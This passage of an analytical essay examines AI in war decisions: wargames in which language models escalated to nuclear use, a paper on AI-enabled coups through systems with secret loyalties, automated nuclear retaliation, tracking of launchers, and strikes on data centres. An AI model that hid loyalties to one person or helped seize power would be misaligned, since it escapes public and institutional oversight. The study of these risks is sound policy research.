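Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and some of the rules encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and a player could win with a nuclear strike. The briefings described one leader as unpredictable and in some games told a player that the opportunity might not come again. No humans played, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. Rivera and colleagues gave several of their simulated countries conflicting aims from the start and warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

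The models in all three studies also made the decisions, whereas an adviser answers a leader's questions. The leader can ask for the case against an attack, compare the answer with the foreign minister's, and ignore both. None of the studies ran the closer test of giving human leaders the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and comparing their decisions.

The high rate of nuclear use in the games is therefore poor evidence that a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The games more strongly suggest that a model's caution can depend on details its buyers never thought to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since Payne's games, and those models may behave quite differently. Anyone who wants to use one as an adviser should run new tests that include deadlines, accidents and losing positions.

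### What holds leaders back

People restrain leaders in several ways. Voters object when soldiers die. The United States pulled out of Somalia within months of losing 18 soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993. Soldiers may refuse orders, as the Soviet special forces did when the leaders of the August 1991 coup wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. Officials can resign, leak a plan or work slowly.

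Robotic forces could weaken the first two restraints, because robots follow orders and their loss leaves no grieving families. Automated ministries could weaken the third. A plan to freeze a neighbouring country's assets and call up reservists normally passes through dozens of officials, any of whom can ask whether it is legal. If AI agents carry it out within limits the cabinet set months earlier, those officials may not know about it until it is reported in the news.

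*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most developed version of this argument, though it is about seizing power at home. Leaders of past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could do those people's work, so a small group might seize power without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and government with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve the state. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup. Leaders who no longer needed soldiers' consent to stay in power could also start a war without it.

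This depends on machines that can replace most of an army and a government, which nobody has yet. People drive Ukraine's ground robots, which mainly carry supplies. Air power has already removed much of the risk to the attacker's own forces. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Robots would make the biggest difference on the ground, where they have so far achieved the least, because invading and occupying a country still kills many of the attacker's soldiers.

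Human restraints on leaders also fail often. Robin Cook resigned from the British cabinet over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Britain invaded anyway. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Sometimes subordinates push for war while the leader hesitates, as President Kennedy's generals did when they urged air strikes on Cuba in 1962. Replacing officers with machines removes the hawks as well as the doubters, so the decision depends more on the leader's character.

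### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Machines can also make it easier for a leader not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that the expected deaths, about 150, were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American plane nearby. Both sides treated a machine as something they could lose or destroy without starting a war.

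In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through crises in which they lost either a drone or an aircraft with its crew. Those who lost a drone retaliated less. Lin-Greenberg also argues that states fly more missions when no pilot is at risk.

These two effects work in opposite directions. If ten crewed flights each have a 4 percent chance of starting a serious clash, a state can expect 0.4 clashes. If it sends 20 drones instead and the chance per flight falls to 2 percent, it can still expect 0.4. Drones make war more likely only if the number of missions grows faster than the danger of each one shrinks. The balance probably differs between a patrol over the open sea and a flight over a rival's missile base.

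The calming effect also depends on someone having time to decide that a drone isn't worth a war. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, imagines underwater drones from two navies that start fighting because one fails to recognize a warning shot. By the time either government finds out, its drones may have sunk a crewed ship.

### Can AI improve the decision to go to war?

Deeks's scenario comes from a special issue of 14 articles that Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce in *Computer says, “war”*. They expect AI to enter decisions about war either through automated defences, which could start a war without anyone choosing to, or through advice to leaders. They call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", but admit that this is speculation.

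Erskine and Miller worry most that leaders will mistake fluent text for judgement. They describe language models as only predicting the next symbol, unable to reason about what they write. That seems too dismissive of today's models, but the worry does not depend on that description, because a leader may defer even more to an adviser that reasons well and would still be responsible for the war.

The contributors disagree about whether AI would help. Karina Vold, the most hopeful, argues that it could help commanders think more clearly by narrowing the options and making up for tiredness and emotion. Neil Renic argues that leaders learn to make decisions about using force by struggling with them, and that relying on a machine would erode their moral and political wisdom. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis fear that a state that depends on AI will learn less from its mistakes and pay less attention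 to foreign criticism. Yee-Kuang Heng thinks governments can reduce the danger by training decision-makers and changing how they work together.

Most of these works argue their claims without testing them, and they could all be right about different governments. A tired cabinet gets what Vold hopes for if it asks a model to find flaws in its plan, but it runs the risk Renic describes if it asks the model only for a plan.

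### The power to refuse, and the price of delay

Several proposals aim to keep people able to say no. Mitja Sienknecht, another contributor to the special issue, wants an AI oversight body whose members take responsibility for decisions that the systems influence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, outside checks for secret loyalties in those systems, and military systems that do not all answer to one person. More simply, ministers could write down their own estimates before they read the AI's, just as participants in the aircraft experiments had to answer before they saw any advice. This would show how often the AI changed the ministers' minds.

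A machine that refuses unlawful orders could replace some of the restraint that reluctant officers provide. But if a company decides which orders it refuses, the company gains a veto over the government, which is what the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic. If the head of government decides, the refusals may disappear when they are most needed. A law that parliament passes and courts enforce seems the best answer, though it would do little in a state where the leader controls both.

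International rules barely cover the use of AI in decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller point out that most talks on military AI concern weapons used in a war, not systems that help decide whether to start one. In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that mentions the risk of a lower threshold for conflict. The main exception is nuclear weapons, which several nuclear powers have promised to keep under human control.

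Some strategists see an advantage in giving up the power to refuse to fire. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Michael Horowitz's imagined version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships automatically fire on any vessel that breaks the blockade. If Moscow believed the ships would do so, it would know that it could prevent a fight only by keeping its own ships from crossing the line. But Washington would have to prove that nobody could override the weapons, and Moscow might think it was bluffing. A faulty sensor could also start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

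The more common objection to keeping people involved is that delay can be dangerous. A ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and a cyberattack can shut down a power grid before a minister can be reached. A rival that knows a cabinet needs six hours to approve any use of force may try to seize an island in five. Time-limited approval can also encourage a strike, because a commander whose permission expires at midnight has a reason to act before then.

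The objection is strongest for defence against an attack already under way. A government can let machines shoot down missiles aimed at its ships while requiring several people to approve a strike on the country that launched them. Defence and attack are not always easy to separate, since an automatic response to a cyberattack may damage computers in a third country. But a government rarely has to start a war within minutes, as the long American preparations for the 2026 attack on Iran suggest. How long a state can safely wait depends largely on whether its forces would survive a first strike.

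## Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

A government can wait out a crisis if it is sure that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to strike back. AI could weaken that confidence by finding hidden missiles and submarines. It could also raise false alarms, speed up conventional war so much that leaders delegate launch authority in advance, and tempt states to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out all four dangers and the case against each. Michael Horowitz, who developed the theory of how armed forces adopt new technology and was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, warns that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new for evidence to settle the argument.

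### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 truck-mounted launchers, each carrying one nuclear missile, and an enemy attacks them all at once. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, ten survive on average. The chance that the attack destroys all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
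|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even if an attack is 98 percent likely to destroy each missile, there is an 87 percent risk that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy the centre of a city. Large numbers protect the defender, so a state with only four submarines at sea is much less protected. An attack that is 90 percent likely to sink each submarine has a 66 percent chance of sinking all four.

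But real launchers share weaknesses, so their chances of survival are not independent. They may use the same radio, follow the same manual on where to hide, or travel with the same kind of support truck. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker's AI can recognise the support truck. If it can, the attack has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and if it can't, the chance is 80.1 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance that no launcher survives rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 45 percent.

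If an attacker doesn't know whether the AI can recognise the truck, it faces roughly even odds that about 20 launchers will survive and could strike its cities. An attacker that has tested the AI for months and knows it works faces far better odds, and the defender may not know this. The attacker's forces also share weaknesses. If all its weapons get their targets through one satellite, jamming that satellite might save every launcher.

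Decoys help the defender if the attacker can't tell them apart from real launchers. Suppose a state with 100 launchers adds 100 decoys, and the attacker has enough weapons for only 100 targets. On average the attacker aims at 50 real launchers and, with a 90% success rate, destroys 45, which leaves 55. AI that can spot the decoys takes this benefit away.

Horowitz doubts that launchers will become easy targets, mainly because they move. An attacker must track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they drive off. If a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads for that one launcher. With only five minutes between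 the last sighting and the strike, three would be enough. Faster tracking therefore helps a great deal, but only if the weapons are close by or can change course in flight.

Missile defence makes a first strike more tempting, because interceptors that could never stop 100 missiles may be able to stop ten. If each launcher has a 10 percent chance of surviving the strike, and interceptors stop 80 percent of the missiles the attacked state fires back, each of its 100 missiles has a 2 percent chance of reaching its target. The chance that none gets through is 13 percent, the same as for a 98 percent effective strike without missile defence. The United States announced a large expansion of its missile defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. A rival has more reason to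 fear such defences if it doubts that it can hide its launchers.

### Civil data and hidden launchers

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is more worried than Horowitz about tracking. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI, combined with drones, satellites and hacked phones, makes it possible to follow and destroy targets that used to survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. The apps record where customers drive, how fast they pull away from traffic lights and how often they turn left, so the insurer can learn a driver's habits and even tell when a teenager has borrowed the car. Bracken thinks this kind of AI will unavoidably spread into nuclear strategy.

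The comparison explains the method well but makes it sound easier to use on launchers than it would be. Drivers install the app themselves, whereas missile crews leave their phones behind and try to avoid routines. An enemy would have to rely on what other people's devices and records reveal about the crews. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, expresses a similar fear in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that enemies will find American forces through patterns in how they operate.

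An AI-powered state could track launchers better than an air force working alone, because it could combine military intelligence with data from banks, phone companies and shipping firms. This is an inference, as there is no public evidence that any state tracks launchers this way. Suppose a launcher could be at any of 1,000 sites, and three clues point to one of them: drivers' phones show a closed road, a local depot has bought extra diesel, and satellite images show fresh tyre marks. If each clue is ten times more likely when a launcher is present, and the clues are independent, the chance that the launcher is there rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. No single clue would justify investigating the site further, and each may be held by a different organisation.

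The three clues could also have one innocent cause, such as road repairs. The defender could deliberately plant false clues in the attacker's database by closing roads and buying diesel near empty sites. But an AI-powered defender would also have a new secret to protect, because a common system that steers civilian traffic away from missile convoys needs data on where the convoys are going. An enemy that broke into it might learn the position of every launcher.

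### A century of undersea science in ten years

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Horowitz accepts that AI could help find them, for instance by processing signals from sensors on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, a passage that submarines use to reach the Atlantic. But underwater drones are small, have little power and cannot easily send data through water. He thinks an enemy would need so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter as much as better AI.

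Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI also produced the better batteries and sensors. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science would already be 50 years past the level expected when that submarine retires. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines.

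The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't predict dates, but it does describe one possible route. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, make very sensitive magnetic detectors, but they need extreme cold, so they are difficult to use at sea. AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

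Physics would still limit such a detector's range. A magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect a submarine only about 2.2 times as far away, and it covers 4.6 times the area. If an ordinary sensor could detect a submarine at 5 kilometres, a navy would need about 127,000 of them to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean. It would still need about 27,000 of the more sensitive ones. Watching a narrow passage takes far fewer sensors, so British and Chinese submarines would be easier to detect when they go through known passages, as Horowitz notes they must.

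Horowitz agrees that the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume, so he and OpenAI disagree mainly about speed. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers expected on average that machines would take about 45 years to do mathematical research, and the range of answers began at about 15. Machines were doing it within nine years, which favours OpenAI's view. However, mathematics doesn't require ships or seabed cables, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured how much AI speeds up science as a whole.

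Even a false belief that submarines are becoming easy to find could do harm. A submarine stays in service for decades, while a rival country may be able to improve its detection software every month. A government that expects its submarines to become detectable within ten years may build more missiles now or put its existing ones on higher alert.

### False alarms and the Dead Hand

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz write that the alert had the system's highest confidence level and that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch outside Moscow, was supposed to report it at once. He correctly reported a malfunction instead. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

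He was also right about the odds. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Suppose also that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Then about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand each day, about 91 of every 100 alarms from the same system would be real. An officer therefore has to weigh the political situation as well as the satellite data.

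AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. The system might fail in a situation the simulations left out, and an enemy or a third party could feed it false data. Armed forces might also employ fewer watch officers, or automation bias could lead an officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm.

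Horowitz doubts that armed forces would fully automate early warning. They test their systems strictly, dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and know that algorithms can fail. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Faster detection could even make a crisis safer. If software raises the alarm three minutes sooner, the president has three more minutes to find out whether it is real.

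The Soviet Union automated part of its retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order a response, so their engineers built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction*, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on the details and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, but some form of it may still be active.

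Perimeter left the last step to a person. It could also reduce leaders' need to launch on a warning, if they trusted that retaliation would follow their deaths. But a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could look like an attack.

### Faster wars and nuclear weapons without crews

Leaders might want something like Perimeter again if AI makes conventional war much faster. Suppose a rival's drones and missiles could destroy a country's command posts within an hour. The country's leaders might decide to launch on warning, before any warhead lands, or to authorise local commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact. Either policy protects the ability to retaliate but makes accidental war more likely.

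Horowitz replies that states with nuclear weapons already plan for losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat would not catch them unprepared. He acknowledges one serious complication, which is that some states use the same command networks for conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy that attacks such a network to win a conventional battle may also cut the link to the nuclear missiles, and the defender can't be sure whether that was the aim.

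States could also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers that can patrol for months or years. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described such a weapon, a Russian underwater drone named Poseidon, though experts disagree about whether it is close to use. The United States chose to have crews fly its new B-21 bomber. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop "very much", especially for nuclear missions.

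A state with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if uncrewed submarines kept some of them at sea at all times, which would help stability. But if a submarine lost contact with its base, its software would have to determine whether an antenna had broken or the country had been destroyed. Horowitz expects most states to reject uncrewed nuclear weapons for this reason, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

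### Confidence in the technology and in the weapons

Horowitz thinks that optimists and pessimists about nuclear AI may both be right, at different times. His argument turns on the gap between how well a technology works and how well people believe it works. He describes three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** A new technology impresses people before it is reliable. This is the most dangerous stage, because officers may trust a warning system that still makes mistakes, or leaders may take risks in a crisis because they think AI has found the enemy's launchers.
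- **Trust gap.** After accidents and disappointments, people trust the technology less than it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In a nuclear crisis, an officer might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.
- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Training can speed this up.

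The stages don't always follow in sequence. An early accident can make an organisation abandon a useful technology. In a missile warning centre, slightly more distrust than the technology warrants may be a good thing.

Horowitz thinks a state's willingness to risk automation depends on how sure it is of its second-strike capability. A state confident that its submarines will survive has little reason to accept an unreliable machine for the sake of speed, but one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first hour may take the chance. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed carriers fits this pattern, because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and relies more on nuclear weapons.

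Horowitz adds that dictators may accept more risk than elected leaders, because they distrust their own officers and machines don't disobey. Such a ruler also loses the chance that an officer will recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The speed of progress also matters. He worries most about software that is good enough for armed forces to want but not yet safe enough to use.

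This account of who will be tempted is persuasive, and the Soviet fear that led to Perimeter supports it. But it treats a state's confidence mainly as something that predates AI, whereas in OpenAI's scenario AI would itself reduce that confidence. A state that saw its rival's sensors improve might automate its own launch procedures, and the rival might then feel less safe too. Horowitz's two dangers, better surveillance and reckless automation, could therefore reinforce each other.

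Calibration may also be harder to achieve than he suggests. Pilots had millions of flights in which to learn how far to trust autopilots, but warning officers almost never see a real attack. Developers also now replace AI models so often that experience with one version may be of little use in judging the next.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state could also automate its nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. A threat against a nuclear-armed enemy may look like a bluff, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not take survival into account unless somebody programmed it to. Handing it the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

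Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that the threat is in place.

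| | 800 British adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely?** | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No; about 39% either way |
| **Did it make people less willing to defy the threat?** | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it make an accident seem more likely?** | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

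In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. More than 40 percent wanted to defy the threat in either case. The second experiment omitted the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs read both versions, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

The MPs gave the most puzzling answers. They became more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Automation also had smaller drawbacks for Russia than the researchers expected. In the first two experiments, it did not make people see Russia as more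 threatening or want to spend more on defence.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article for a wider audience, reports that automation made threats more credible and people readier to back down, but only the first experiment clearly showed both effects. The main practical problem with automatic threats is that an enemy may not believe them, and the experiments removed this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on.

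Still, the results suggest that a reckless leader could gain something from such a system, even one that might not exist. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a warning and don't recommend building one. But Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, the retired colonel who wants technology added to the instruments of national power, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington.

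### How far nuclear AI has come

Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which American, Chinese and Russian forces are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control.

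The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI that guards a nuclear network against hackers is already part of nuclear command and control, but it doesn't choose targets or launch weapons. Scharre and Depp are more specific about American priorities, but much less is public about China and Russia. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees signs that both the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

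The American defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Britain, France and China have also made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

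### What agreements could verify

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither side had to give up much, because neither is known to want anything else. The statement is still useful because it gives both governments a principle to build on and makes it more embarrassing for either to plan openly for automatic launch. But it doesn't define human control, and it covers only the final decision, so a leader who approved a strike because AI had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not be violating it.

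Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026, when they agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate but don't limit their weapons. The new measures have no means of enforcement or verification. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the first talks were still due as of mid-November, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

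Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. He takes the idea from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings. If China planned to test a group of underwater drones near an American fleet, it could announce the test beforehand. If one of the drones then rammed a ship, Washington would have some reason to believe the collision was an accident. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Its main weakness is that nobody can see from outside how autonomous a machine is.

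In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them. Sisson proposes that only people be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same thing by the term. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

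| Measure | What a rival could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement of November 2024** | Whether the other government still repeats it and has changed its public doctrine | Whether a person really decides or just approves what software recommends |
| **Autonomous incidents agreement** | Whether the other side gave notice, and where its machines went | How autonomous they were, and whether an accident was real |
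| **Limits on AI cyberattacks** | That an attack happened and, sometimes, where it came from | Whether a person ordered it |
| **Shared definition of human control** | Whether published rules follow it | Whether officers follow it in a crisis |
| **AI incident hotline** | Whether anyone answers | Whether the caller is telling the truth |

During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that no Chinese official wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A hotline is of little use during a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes unless the officer who answers has permission to speak.

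Inspectors could verify earlier treaties by counting missiles, but they can't check that way whether software leaves a decision to a person, and an operator could change the code after they left. Letting a rival study the software might also help it break in. Horowitz therefore sees most promise in sharing safety methods that don't make a weapon more capable, although he says it is still unclear how that would work for AI.

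Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, is fairly hopeful about an agreement. It argues that armed forces adopt AI so slowly that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, and that companies' testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to include. But the political setting is poor, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it.

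The Arms Control Association wants a binding promise of human control, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. It also urges states to give up plans for immediate retaliation. A government could do this without inspecting anyone's software, but only if it trusted its own weapons to survive an attack. A state with 100 well-hidden launchers can wait for proof that an attack is real, but it may not dare to if it thinks its rival has learned to find them by recognising their support trucks.

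## What new dangers come from joining civil and military systems?

Joining civil and military systems can be dangerous even for states without nuclear weapons. An enemy may bomb a computer that banks share with the army. A rival may mistake several unrelated events for parts of one plan. A single fault may also stop many ministries at once.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to companies and governments. Soon afterwards a drone exploded near a third AWS centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), this was the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial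 data centres.

Iran very probably aimed at the two Emirati data centres. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and that a data centre is a large target. Iran's aim in Bahrain is less clear, because AWS described a strike close to its building, not on it. But *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars news agency as saying that Iran had deliberately targeted the site to identify its role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests in Asia Times that Iran may have hit the centres simply because it could. They are big and fragile and have no air defences of their own, and Iranian weapons also struck airports and hotels.

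About 60 AWS services failed at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre went down, as did the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem, and other large banks reported interruptions. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the banks' problems to the strikes, but The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported at the time that the link was unclear.

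There is no public evidence that any armed force was using the three centres. AWS did not answer a reporter's question about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its bases, though an Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that some less sensitive data might have been in the Gulf.

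RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it struck were used for military work. But Iran knew that AWS works for the Pentagon, and RUSI notes that AWS hosts Maven, the American targeting platform. The strikes are therefore weak evidence that military work made these buildings targets, and better evidence that an enemy may attack on suspicion alone. RUSI adds that Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors and disrupt daily life, and neither aim required it to suspect military use.

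Another Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain around the start of April (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with missiles, but AWS did not confirm this on its status page (w.media, 2026, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). An attacker can also quickly force a data centre to shut down without hitting the servers, by disabling its cooling units. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states that rely on AI, using a diagram of assumptions rather than evidence. It includes electricity and water among the things a rival might attack, and both supplies also serve homes and hospitals.

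### When the law allows an attack

Under the law of war, a data centre is civilian unless its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Suppose one building holds a navy's targeting software and a country's bank records. The software makes the building a military target. If the navy removes the software and does not plan to return, the building becomes civilian again, even if the navy still has a contract with its owner. An article in Just Security explains that calling the building "critical" makes no legal difference. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

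Iran's stated reason therefore counts against it, because an attacker has to establish what a building is for before bombing it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes more cautiously that the strikes were illegal if no armed force was using the centres or was almost certain to use them, but that too little information is public for a final judgement.

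Even when a building is a military target, an attack is illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States and Israel treat the whole of a shared building as military, so they don't count the loss of a bank's servers inside it as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says it does count. On either view, an attacker must consider patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its systems. Inconvenience doesn't count, so people locked out of their bank accounts get little protection unless they go hungry as a result. An AI-powered state would probably connect payments and public records early, which are among the things the law protects least.

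Just Security argues that if the navy has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one building gains the attacker less, so the civilian harm is harder to justify. But UNIDIR argues that an attacker should ignore backups when assessing the military advantage.

### Keeping military and civil computing apart

ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) proposes that states separate military from civilian computing, physically or technically, as far as feasible. South Korea already keeps sensitive defence documents in a separate centre, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Microsoft runs two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, that serve only the Pentagon, according to The Intercept (2026). A state that can't afford this separation could at least keep military software away from hospital and bank records, which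 Just Security suggests as a last resort.

Keeping military systems separate from civil ones has drawbacks. UNIDIR writes that only commercial companies can currently run computing on the scale that modern armed forces want, and Israel argues that these companies offer chips and storage that its own data centres lack. A shared cloud can also be harder to destroy than one or two military data centres, because its customers can move their work to another country. Ukraine has expanded its digital public services under Russian bombardment partly by moving work abroad.

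Separation also protects civilians only if the enemy can see it and cares. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which buildings, and The Intercept quotes a lawyer who says even the companies may not know exactly what their centres support. A government could announce that certain centres do no military work, but inspectors would find the claim as hard to verify as human control of nuclear weapons.

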